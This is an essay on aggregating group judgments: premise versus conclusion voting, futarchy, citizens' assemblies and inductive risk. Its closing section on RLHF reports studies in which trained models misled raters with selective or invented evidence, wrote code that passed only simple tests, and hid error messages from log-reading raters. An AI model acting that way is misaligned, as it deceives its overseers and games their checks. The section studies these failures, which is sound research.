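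The votes can happen at different times. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending. If the party has ruled out borrowing, a majority against those cuts would leave it with a budget that doesn't balance, even if every member's own budget does.

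### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that other voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a group considers two claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Every member accepts or rejects each one without contradiction, and accepts whatever follows from their other views. The group's own views should meet the same standard, and its voting rule should satisfy three conditions:

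- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views that members could consistently hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No rule can meet all these conditions. In the contract case, two of the three judges accept each of the statements "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both". Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the court to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, and if it accepts none, it must hold that there were both a valid contract and a breach while denying each of them. The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges if we add pairs in which one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects both. With an even number,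 half the judges can accept the conclusion while half deny it, and the court must then accept both the conclusion and its denial, or neither.

Systematicity is the most questionable condition. Mongin reviews later theorems that allow a group to use different rules for different claims. Even so, only degenerate rules, such as dictatorships, meet the theorems' conditions when the claims have enough logical connections.

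Averaging credences avoids the contradiction. If we count each yes as a credence of 1 and each no as 0, the judges' averages are 2/3 for a valid contract, 2/3 for a breach and 1/3 for both. These are coherent probabilities, and the contradiction appears only when the court rounds them to yes or no.

A group that has to answer yes or no can relax one of the requirements. Members might talk until they can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority view on every question is then the middle member's view. The group could also give someone the authority to resolve contradictions, or require larger majorities. For three questions, requiring more than two thirds prevents contradictions, but the judges in the contract case would then reach no finding. The remaining option is to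 give some questions priority, as premise voting does.

### Which procedure is more accurate

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures using Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if voters judge a question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter.

Suppose each of three judges has a 0.7 chance of being right about each premise, independently of the other judges and of the other premise. A majority is right about a given premise with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If both premises are true, premise voting reaches the right verdict only if the majority is right about both, which happens with probability 0.784² ≈ 0.61. With conclusion voting, each judge accepts both premises with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and a majority does so with probability 0.49³ +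 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, which is also about 0.49.

| Chance of the right verdict | Premise voting | Conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Only one true | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Neither true | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Conclusion voting is stricter than premise voting, because at least two judges must each accept both premises. It therefore rejects false charges more often but upholds true ones less often.

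If the premises are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, both procedures are right about 81 percent of the time, but their errors are split differently. Premise voting wrongly finds the defendant liable in 9.6 percent of cases and wrongly clears him in another 9.6 percent. Conclusion voting wrongly finds him liable in 6.3 percent and wrongly clears him in 12.9 percent. A court that most wants to avoid blaming the innocent should therefore vote on the conclusion, while a safety board that most wants to avoid missing a real danger should vote on the premises.

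Premise voting works better than conclusion voting in larger groups. With eleven judges and the same assumptions, premise voting is right 92 percent of the time and conclusion voting 86 percent. Each judge has only a 0.49 probability of recognising a liable defendant, so under conclusion voting, adding judges makes the majority more likely to clear him. This happens whenever the judges' reliability on each premise is between 0.5 and about 0.71. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that conclusion voting does best in small groups with less reliable members, when the premises are seldom true.

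Premise voting is always better if the group also wants to be right about the reasons. Whenever a majority of members are each right about both premises, a majority is also right about each premise, but the reverse need not hold. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that Bovens and Rabinowicz's test was unfair to the alternative, because it counted as a failure every case in which no complete set of answers had an absolute majority. They therefore examine a rule that adopts whichever complete set of answers has the most supporters, but premise voting still does better.

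Reasons matter most when someone can challenge them. In Hartmann and Sprenger's example, an unsuitable job applicant can contest a rejection because the employer gave the wrong reason for it. But suppose a council correctly blocks a new harbour because it thinks the harbour would be unprofitable. The council may not mind learning that the real problem was damage to a marine reserve.

A group that knows how reliable its members are can also treat their votes as evidence. In the contract case, one yes and one no cancel out on each premise, so if each premise started at 0.5, the remaining yes raises it to 0.7. The probability that both are true is then 0.49, so the two possible verdicts are almost equally likely to be right. With three judges, the two procedures disagree only when the votes form this pattern, which is why their overall accuracy is so similar. If each judge were right 90 percent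 of the time, the probability that both premises are true would be 0.81, and premise voting would clearly give the better verdict.

### Strategic votes and the choice of procedure

These calculations assume that people vote honestly. Under premise voting, Judge A has a reason not to. She believes that there was a contract but no breach, so she thinks the defendant is not liable, but he will lose if she votes honestly. If she votes against the contract as well, only Judge C supports that premise and the defendant wins. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that conclusion voting gives her no such opportunity, since she can vote for the verdict she believes in. But conclusion voting makes it easier to ignore the official criteria. A professor who is supposed to judge a candidate for tenure on both teaching and research can vote on research alone without anyone knowing.

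Whoever chooses the premises can also affect the result. Suppose a job requires a candidate to speak French or German, and to have managed either people or budgets. Of three interviewers, one thinks she speaks only French, another thinks she speaks only German, and the third thinks she speaks neither. They disagree in the same way about her experience. If they voted on the four qualifications separately, all four votes would fail and she would be rejected, but votes on "French or German" and "people or budgets" would both pass, so she would get the job.

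People's preferences between the procedures are also unstable. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon describes seven judges choosing someone for a post that needs a young, trilingual person. Four think the candidate is young and four think she is trilingual, but only two think she is both. In two later experiments, Bonnefon found that framing the judgments positively or negatively could reverse the same participants' preference between the procedures, leading to large swings in the verdicts they endorsed.

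Kornhauser and Sager think that neither method is always better. They suggest that when a court meets the paradox, the judges should hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more and how serious the consequences will be. By then, however, everyone knows which method leads to which verdict, so judges A and B could get the verdict they want by voting to use the conclusion method. A group that makes decisions regularly would do better to choose a method before it sees the votes.

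### One factual premise and one value premise

One premise can also be about facts and another about values. Suppose three councillors will adopt a health policy if it cuts deaths and the reduction is worth the cost. In the table, the cost is 1. Each councillor votes yes on the facts if their credence that the policy cuts deaths is above 0.5, and yes on the values if they value the reduction at more than 1.

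| | Credence that the policy cuts deaths | Value if it does | Expected benefit | Votes on fact, value and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | Yes, no, no |
| Sam | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.84 | No, yes, no |
| Tess | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.26 | Yes, yes, yes |
| Average | 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.94 | |

The policy passes under premise voting and fails under conclusion voting. The numerical methods split the same way. Two-stage aggregation multiplies the average credence by the average value, which gives an expected benefit of 0.7 × 1.67 = 1.17, so the policy passes. Ex ante aggregation averages the councillors' own expected benefits, which gives 0.94, so the policy fails.

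Votes are a cruder version of both methods, because they leave out how confident people are and how much they care. Suppose all three councillors had a credence of 0.6 and valued the reduction in deaths at 1.5. They would vote yes on both premises, so premise voting would adopt the policy. But each would expect a benefit of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so all three would oppose it. The two-stage method also gives 0.9 and rejects the policy. A council that wants to separate facts from values should therefore ask its members for credences and values instead of votes, if they can give them.

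### When premise voting overrules everyone

Voting on the premises can produce a result that every member rejects, even when each member's verdict follows strictly from their yes-or-no answers. List and Pettit describe three employee-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

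| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every premise passes, so premise voting would make them buy a guard that none of them wants to pay for. Nehring examines how far a group can avoid such violations of the Pareto principle. When the conclusion requires every premise, raising the voting threshold is enough to avoid them. If each of three premises needs more than two thirds of the votes, then fewer than a third of the members reject each one that passes. When all three pass, at least one member must have accepted all of them, so the group can never approve something that everyone opposes.

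This fails for more complicated decisions. Suppose a fund supports projects that meet at least two of four criteria. Each of its three members thinks a project meets the first criterion and one other, but each names a different other one. All three want to fund it, but only the first criterion gets a majority, so the fund turns the project down. If one vote were enough to pass a criterion, the fund would accept this project. But it would also accept a project that all three members wanted to reject, if two of them each thought it met one criterion and named different ones.

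Nehring proves that a rule that decides the four criteria separately can avoid this problem only by making one member a dictator, if it respects unanimity on each criterion and extra support for a criterion never counts against it. This is true even if the rule uses different thresholds for different criteria. The same holds for any decision that depends on at least five premises, if no single premise is necessary or sufficient for approval and accepting a premise never counts against approval.

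A group can avoid the conflict by not deciding the premises separately. One such rule chooses the consistent set of answers whose least popular answer has the most support. In an example of Nehring's, seven judges will award damages if the defendant had a duty of care and was negligent. They find a duty by 5 to 2 and negligence by 4 to 3, but oppose damages by 5 to 2. The rule overrides the narrowest majority, so the panel finds no negligence. If two of the five judges who found a duty change their minds, the majority views become consistent, and the panel finds that the defendant was negligent, even though no judge has changed their view on negligence.

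### Whether the group should give way

Nehring thinks that a group should respect its members' unanimous verdict when they share a self-interest in the outcome, but not always when they share a responsibility to someone else. The employees will pay for the guard and live with the danger, so they resemble the investors who decline to put their own money into a project. Three judges who all oppose damages for different reasons resemble the trustees investing for a child, because their own wishes don't count.

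The judges' agreement could still be evidence about the right verdict. Nehring argues that it adds nothing if the premises depend on separate evidence, because each judge's verdict follows from their views on the premises, which the panel has already counted. It should then make no difference whether the same judge doubts several premises or different judges doubt one each.

If the judges' votes are independent evidence, accuracy can also be a reason to overrule them. Suppose damages require three premises, each of which had a prior probability of 0.5 and passes by two to one, as in the employees' vote. If each judge is right 90 percent of the time, each premise now has a probability of 0.9, and the probability that all three are true is 0.73. Damages are then probably due, although every judge says they aren't. If the judges are right only 70 percent of the time, the probability that all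 three are true is 0.34, and the judges' shared verdict is probably correct. Nehring's argument doesn't use this reasoning, because he assumes that everyone already knows everyone else's judgments and has nothing left to discuss.

Nehring's view implies, strangely, that a single trustee who gives an investment a 9 percent chance of success should decline it, but two trustees who each give it 9 percent for opposite reasons may have a duty to invest together. He suggests that sharing responsibility creates a group agent whose beliefs can differ from those of all its members. He leaves open what to do when members have both a responsibility and a legitimate interest of their own, as town councillors often do.

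### Pooling probabilities for the premises

The conflict with unanimity remains when people give probabilities instead of votes. Nehring gives an example with six independent conditions in three pairs, where a project succeeds if both conditions in at least one pair hold. Three people each give two of the conditions a high probability, say 0.9, and the other four a low one, say 0.1.

Suppose each person's two high probabilities are for the same pair, and each person favours a different pair. Each then gives the project about a 0.81 probability of success. Now suppose each person's high probabilities fall in two different pairs, with every condition still getting one high probability and two low ones. Each person's probability of success is now about 0.18. If the project should go ahead only when success is more likely than not, everyone wants to go ahead in the first case and nobody does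 in the second. But a group that pools the probabilities for each condition separately and treats its members alike gets the same six probabilities in both cases, so it must make the same decision in both and overrule everyone in one of them.

Dietrich and List defend this kind of pooling anyway. In their premise-based approach, a group's probability for a premise depends only on its members' credences in that premise, but its probability for a combination of premises can draw on other information. For example, the group would calculate the probability of "rain or heat" from its members' pooled credences in rain, their pooled credences in heat, and an estimate of how the two are correlated.

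This stops applying the event-by-event requirement to combinations, where it is least plausible, but keeps it for the questions people reason from. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test can identify these questions. They also note that agreement about a combination may be spurious.

The approach still limits how the group can pool the premises. Dietrich and List use three claims about the climate: carbon dioxide is above a certain threshold, a level above that threshold would make Arctic summers ice-free, and Arctic summers are ice-free. If the first two are true, the third must be too. Dietrich and List prove that if the group also preserves any agreement that one premise, or its denial, is certain given another, it must use a linear pool for the premises, with the same weights for every premise.

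To see why the group can't follow different experts on different premises, suppose a chemist is certain of all three claims. An oceanographer is certain that a level above the threshold would melt the ice, but also that carbon dioxide is below the threshold and that the ice remains. If the group follows the chemist on carbon dioxide and the oceanographer on ice, it will be certain that the level is above the threshold, that this would melt the ice, and that the ice has not melted. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives 0.5 for carbon dioxide, 1 for the link and 0.5 for ice-free summers, which is coherent. Under similar conditions, a group that votes yes or no on each premise has to make one member a dictator.

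## Leaving facts to experts and values to the public

A group that decides facts and values separately can ask different people about each. Ruth, Sam and Tess each judged whether a health policy would cut deaths and whether the reduction would be worth its cost. Their council could have asked epidemiologists the first question and residents the second. This is attractive because some people know far more than others about what reduces deaths, while nobody has an obvious claim to know better what the residents should care about.

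There are at least three ways of organising this division.

| | Who supplies the values | Who supplies the beliefs | How the two meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Citizens, by choosing aims | Experts | Legislators and officials choose the means |
| Futarchy | Elected representatives, by defining a measure of welfare | Traders in betting markets | A policy becomes law if traders expect it to raise welfare |
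| Citizens' assembly | Randomly chosen citizens | Expert witnesses, as judged by the same citizens | Members vote on recommendations |

### Citizens choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks ordinary citizens are competent to choose the aims of government, but would have to become experts in economics, sociology and political science to know the best means of achieving them. His solution, as quoted in a blog post that criticises his view, *values only voting* (2017), is that citizens define the aims and legislators devise the means. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), Christiano considers how experts fit into this arrangement.

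Britain has run its monetary policy in a similar way since 1997. The government sets an inflation target, which has been 2 percent since 2003, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. When inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, the Bank had clearly missed the target, but it was much harder to tell whether the committee had made a mistake or been unlucky with energy prices. The target also left the committee with a value judgment to make, because bringing inflation down faster would probably have put more people out of work.

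The same gap appears whenever citizens choose aims without saying how to trade them off. Nearly everyone wants both low inflation and low unemployment, but if citizens don't say how much of one they would give up for the other, whoever chooses the means has to decide how to weigh them.

### Betting on what will work

The economist Robin Hanson would replace the advisers with a market. Under his proposal, called futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. Hanson argues in *Futarchy* against simply putting known experts in charge, because they might act in their own interest and would soon stop being the people who know most. Anyone can bet in a market, and those who overrate their knowledge lose their money and with it their influence.

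Suppose representatives measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. In one market, people trade a ticket that will pay a number of euros equal to the welfare score in ten years' time, but the organisers cancel every trade if the government doesn't adopt the policy. In a second market, they cancel every trade if it does. If the tickets settle at 0.62 euros in the first market and 0.58 in the second, traders expect more welfare with the policy than without it, and the policy becomes law. The rule is to adopt a policy when

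E[W | policy] > E[W | no policy]

This is a two-stage method with different people at each stage. The representatives supply the group utility, and the market supplies the expectation.

Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, starts by defining welfare as an average of the square root of future GDP, discounted by a few percent a year, and suggests adding lifespan, leisure and environmental quality. Representatives also have to decide how much foreigners and future children count. They could cheat, for example by giving the nation a huge bonus in the formula if a certain road gets built, so that traders would have to predict that the road will raise welfare. Hanson suggests that courts could forbid this, and says that at worst the system would turn back into something like ordinary democracy.

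As evidence that markets forecast well, he cites a study in which betting markets came closer than opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. But futarchy requires estimates of what a policy would cause, while an election market only has to predict what will happen.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight shows how a prediction market can favour the option that is less likely to succeed. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People trade tickets that pay 1 euro for heads, and the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the tickets on the other. If traders might find out what kind of coin B is before the market closes, they will pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads. Good news will raise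 B's price and the ticket will pay out, while bad news will lower B's price, so the organisers will flip A and refund the tickets on B.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are biased when information can arrive after people trade and before the decision. He thinks a group can avoid this by letting insiders trade, announcing the timing of the decision just before making it, and offering "wait" as a third option in the market. Without these precautions, the bias can lead to a much worse choice. Suppose coin B has only a 45 percent chance of being the good kind, and the news is as likely to come after the market closes as before. A ticket on B then pays out in 45 percent of cases and is refunded in 27.5 percent, so its fair price is 0.45/0.725 = 0.62 euros, above the 0.60 for coin A. If the market closes before the news, the organisers will flip B and accept a 45 percent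 chance of heads when coin A offered 60 percent.

Traders may also have reasons to mislead. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win.

### A decision market in practice

Optimism, an organisation that runs a group of linked blockchains, tried a decision market from March to June 2025. The market and Optimism's usual grants council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The grants were meant to increase the amount of money users kept in these projects on Optimism's chains over 84 days. The forecasters used play money, though Optimism offered the best of them real tokens.

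According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the council each chose five projects and agreed on two. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about 32.5 million dollars more than deposits in the council's, but most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst performer of all the projects chosen. With only three differing choices on each side, this is hardly evidence that one method is better.

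The forecasts were poor. Traders expected the market's five projects to gain about 239 million dollars in total, roughly 200 million too much. Optimism suggests this was partly because traders used play money and lost nothing by guessing too high. A council member objected that the comparison was unfair, because the council normally studies detailed plans but had received little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

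The choice of measure shows how values can enter such a system with little debate. Optimism used growth in deposits because it fitted the organisation's goal for that season. One reader pointed out that, since the measure was in dollars, some of the growth might only reflect changes in currency values. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may determine the values built into a decision market, even if members approve it in a routine vote. Using real money would not solve this problem. Traders risk their own money on MetaDAO, a platform that at least a dozen teams have joined, according to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, but somebody still has to decide what those traders are betting on.

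### Citizens who question the experts

Citizens' assemblies rely on discussion instead of prices. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 randomly chosen members and was chaired by a Supreme Court judge, spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. Members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaigners and women with personal experience, and discussed the evidence in small groups. In the final ballots, 64 percent voted that abortion should be lawful whatever the reason, and most of them favored a limit on the stage of pregnancy. In a May 2018 referendum, 66.4 percent of voters chose to remove the ban.

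The two figures are close, which suggests that the members' values were fairly typical of the country's. We can infer less about how well they judged evidence, because the question was mainly about values. An assembly on flood defences or nuclear power would be a harder test of members' judgment of evidence.

An assembly divides the labour less strictly than the other two designs. The experts supply evidence, but each member decides which experts to believe and then votes on the whole recommendation. The votes therefore combine beliefs with values, as in conclusion voting, although every member has heard the same evidence. Whoever chooses the experts has a lot of power. *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) reports that, in one researcher's experience, this choice is highly significant, and recommends opposing briefs.

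Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, counts citizens' assemblies among the "shortcuts" that threaten the public's control over its own government, since most people take no part in the discussion. Ireland's referendum partly met this objection, because the assembly could only recommend a change and the voters had to decide.

### Whether scientists can leave values out

All three designs assume that someone can supply the facts without supplying values too. The argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, casts doubt on this. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. To accept one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be surer that a drug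 doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

The threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose a town is deciding whether to remove a chemical from its water, and p is the probability that the chemical is dangerous. A missed danger costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, while correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the chemical in the water has an expected cost of 9p, and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The town should remove it if

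9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1

In general, the threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a missed danger. It is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed danger. So a toxicologist who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of danger and tells the town the water is safe enough to leave alone has in effect decided that a missed danger is at most four times as bad as a false alarm.

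Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that the people who use the results should apply their own thresholds. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be much surer that the batch is clean than a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys. No single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can suit them both, so Jeffrey would have the scientist report the probability that the batch is clean and let each of them decide whether it is high enough.

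Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, which is again a value judgment. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even that, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. For a council the regress is probably harmless, since it makes little difference whether a toxicologist says 0.20 or 0.21. Larger choices made before anyone calculates a probability are more worrying.

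### Choices inside the research

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds such choices in research on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel often disagreed, so they voted, and an article about their work called four votes out of seven a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

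A pathologist will miss some cancers by classifying every borderline growth as harmless, or raise some false alarms by classifying them all as malignant. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally prevent either habit from distorting the comparison between groups. It couldn't here, because the livers of the rats on higher doses showed other signs of poisoning, from which a pathologist could infer the dose.

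Scientists also had to choose a model to estimate the danger at low doses. In one model, dioxin is harmless below some threshold, while in the other the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The study found no significant increase in tumours at the lowest dose, but it had only 50 female rats at each dose. If that dose had given each rat an extra 1 percent chance of cancer, there would still have been a 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 chance of no extra tumours. American regulators were trying to limit lifetime risks to one in a million, so the choice of model mattered far more than the rat results at that dose.

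In her 2000 paper, Douglas distinguishes using values to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate from treating a value as evidence, which she thinks is never legitimate for scientists. She returned to the subject in a book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009).

A defender of Jeffrey can answer that borderline slides and competing models are more things to be uncertain about. A pathologist can give a growth a 40 percent chance of being malignant, and a toxicologist can give each model a credence and average their predictions. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen argues that Douglas has not refuted Jeffrey's position. This seems right in principle, but in practice nobody can attach a credence to every judgment in a two-year study, and many of those judgments are no longer visible by the time a council sees the result. A group can therefore approach a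 separation of facts from values but not fully achieve it.

If experts are asked to be cautious on the council's behalf, the council may also count caution twice without knowing it. Suppose the experts resolve every doubt in favour of public health, and report a probability of 0.1 when an even-handed reading of the evidence would give 0.05. If the council then applies its own threshold of 0.1, it will remove the chemical at an even-handed probability of 0.05, as if a missed danger were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than the 9 times it intended.

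### Who counts as an expert

The division also requires the public to agree on whom to ask. When forecasters have long records, a group can weight them by their past accuracy, but nobody has a long record on the effects of a new chemical. Without such records, people tend to judge experts by whether their conclusions sound plausible, and each side ends up with experts who agree with it. Deciding which experts are reliable is itself a factual judgment, so the public can't leave every factual question to experts.

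The choice of experts matters most when their values correlate with their findings. Suppose toxicologists who worry most about the cost of regulation put the probability of danger at 0.05, and those who worry most about public health put it at 0.25. A panel with four of the first group and one of the second averages 0.09, just below the town's threshold. A panel with one of the first and four of the second averages 0.21. A mayor who appoints the panel can therefore decide the policy while claiming to leave the facts to experts.

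Governments can also change the findings after the experts have reported. Mayo (1988) describes what happened to the EPA's work on formaldehyde when the Reagan administration took over in 1981. New officials reassessed the agency's data, deleted the highest risk estimates and gave less weight to the rat studies that had found harm.

A correlation between experts' values and their factual estimates doesn't prove bias. People who discover that a chemical is dangerous may come to care more about regulating it. Hanson notes that toxicologists tend to see lower risks and greater benefits in chemicals than the public does, and he takes gaps like this as a sign that experts know more. The gap could also arise because people who are comfortable with chemicals are more likely to become toxicologists. A group can test for bias by giving the same raw data to experts with different values. If their estimates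 converge, their values probably didn't have much effect on them.

Members of the public also know facts that experts don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials restricted sheep sales in parts of Cumbria and expected the problem to pass within about three weeks. They based this on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the peaty soil of the hills plants could keep absorbing it, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that scientists had ignored what farmers knew about their own animals. When researchers fenced sheep into test plots, farmers warned that the animals would not thrive there, and the researchers later abandoned the trial.

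Under a strict division, those farmers would have been consulted only about their values. Residents can instead give evidence at the factual stage, for example about which cellars flood first. Markets have an advantage here because they don't require people to explain their judgments. Hanson mentions research showing that the most successful racetrack bettors know things they can't put into words.

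### Keeping the values visible

A group that leaves facts to experts and values to the public should ask the experts, whether they are toxicologists or AI systems, to publish probabilities instead of verdicts such as "safe" or "unproven". Where experts disagree about a model or a borderline case, they should publish the result under each reading, so that the pathologists' four votes out of seven aren't reported as a consensus.

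Experts should also state the value judgments they could not avoid, such as which error they tried harder to prevent. Rudner thought that scientific objectivity required scientists to be precise about these judgments, and that those who ignored them would still make them, but haphazardly. A council can also use the statement to check whether it is about to add caution that the experts have already applied.

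Finally, the group should rerun the analysis under other values. Suppose the toxicologists put the probability of danger at 0.06 if the chemical has a harmless dose and 0.16 if it does not.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Remove the chemical above | If the probability is 0.06 | If the probability is 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.20 | Leave it | Leave it |
| 9 times | 0.10 | Leave it | Remove it |
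| 19 times | 0.05 | Remove it | Remove it |

The choice of model changes the decision only if a missed danger is between about 5 and 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If every resident's ratio is below 5, or every resident's is above 16, the town can decide now without waiting for the toxicologists to agree. If most residents are in between, another study might be worth paying for. If some are below 5 and others above 16, settling which model is right won't make them agree, and the council has to find a way to weigh their values.

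## Whether an AI that acts for many people should pool beliefs and values separately

A town that wants to separate facts from values can put different questions to its experts and its residents. Developers who train an AI system to serve many people usually ask a single question that mixes the two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater looks at two outputs and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers then train the system to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The usual formula is

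P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is an output's score. A rater's choice depends both on what they think each output will lead to and on how much they would like the result, but the reward model learns only from the choice.

Suppose 100 raters compare a city's new transport plan with doing nothing. Seventy of them care most about clean air and 30 care most about cost. The plan would make the air cleaner but cost more, and 40 of the 70 wrongly think it would make the air dirtier. The plan gets 30 votes, all from people who care most about clean air and know the plan would improve it. If everyone's beliefs were correct, it would get 70. The formula turns the actual votes into a score difference of ln(30/70) = −0.85, and the informed votes into +0.85.

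A city where everyone knew the facts and 70 people cared most about cost would produce the same votes, which is the identification problem again. A system trained on the votes may therefore recommend cheap, dirty options in other decisions, even when nobody is misinformed. Collecting more votes of the same kind would make the estimate of people's values more precise without correcting it.

### When raters are misinformed

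Training can make raters' beliefs worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a model's outputs before and after RLHF. They gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer about a long text, and ten students ten minutes to check each computer program. Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the outputs. For the questions about the text, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another.

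The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tried. It had only 7 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current systems. But a larger model has the same incentive whenever it is easier to convince raters than to inform them.

Raters can also go wrong because they see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages from a rater who sees only a log. If the rater takes a log without errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding failures. If the rater is suspicious, the assistant may fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

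Evidence about citations is more mixed. In *Search Arena* (2025), users of AI search tools favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (estimated effects of 0.27 and 0.29). But *SciArena* (2025) found that people judging answers about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that human judges penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Developers therefore can't assume that every group of raters is misled by the same features.

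Ratings of a learning system also depend on what raters think it can do. A short road beside a cliff is the better route only if the driver is skilled. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious.

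The analysis covered 138 people, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third. The videos changed people's ratings, presumably without changing their values.

### Correcting for what raters believe

One remedy is to work out what raters believed and interpret their choices accordingly. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure. The person wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. A method that assumes the person knows the grid will infer that they like the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each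 clip as

rewards for the steps shown + value the person expects from the final position

If two clips end in the same position, the second term is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards. Under the paper's assumptions, the method recovers a person's goals even when the person is wrong about what will happen next. The equivalent for the transport plan would be to tell raters both results and ask them to choose between cleaner air at a higher cost and dirtier air at a lower cost. Seventy of the 100 would choose the cleaner air.

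That method still assumes that people understand what they have been shown. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss raters who praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré propose treating the praise as approval of grasping, which the raters thought they saw. In the transport example, a developer who knew that the 40 votes against the plan rested on false beliefs could count them as votes for clean air.

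This gives the developer a lot of power, because someone who wanted the plan could claim that the 30 cost-conscious voters were misinformed too. Even a developer who knows what people believe may be unable to work out their values. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while a method given the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ratings fitted more than one set of values. In the fourth case, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden any errors, so nobody could tell from the ratings how much the rater minded hiding.

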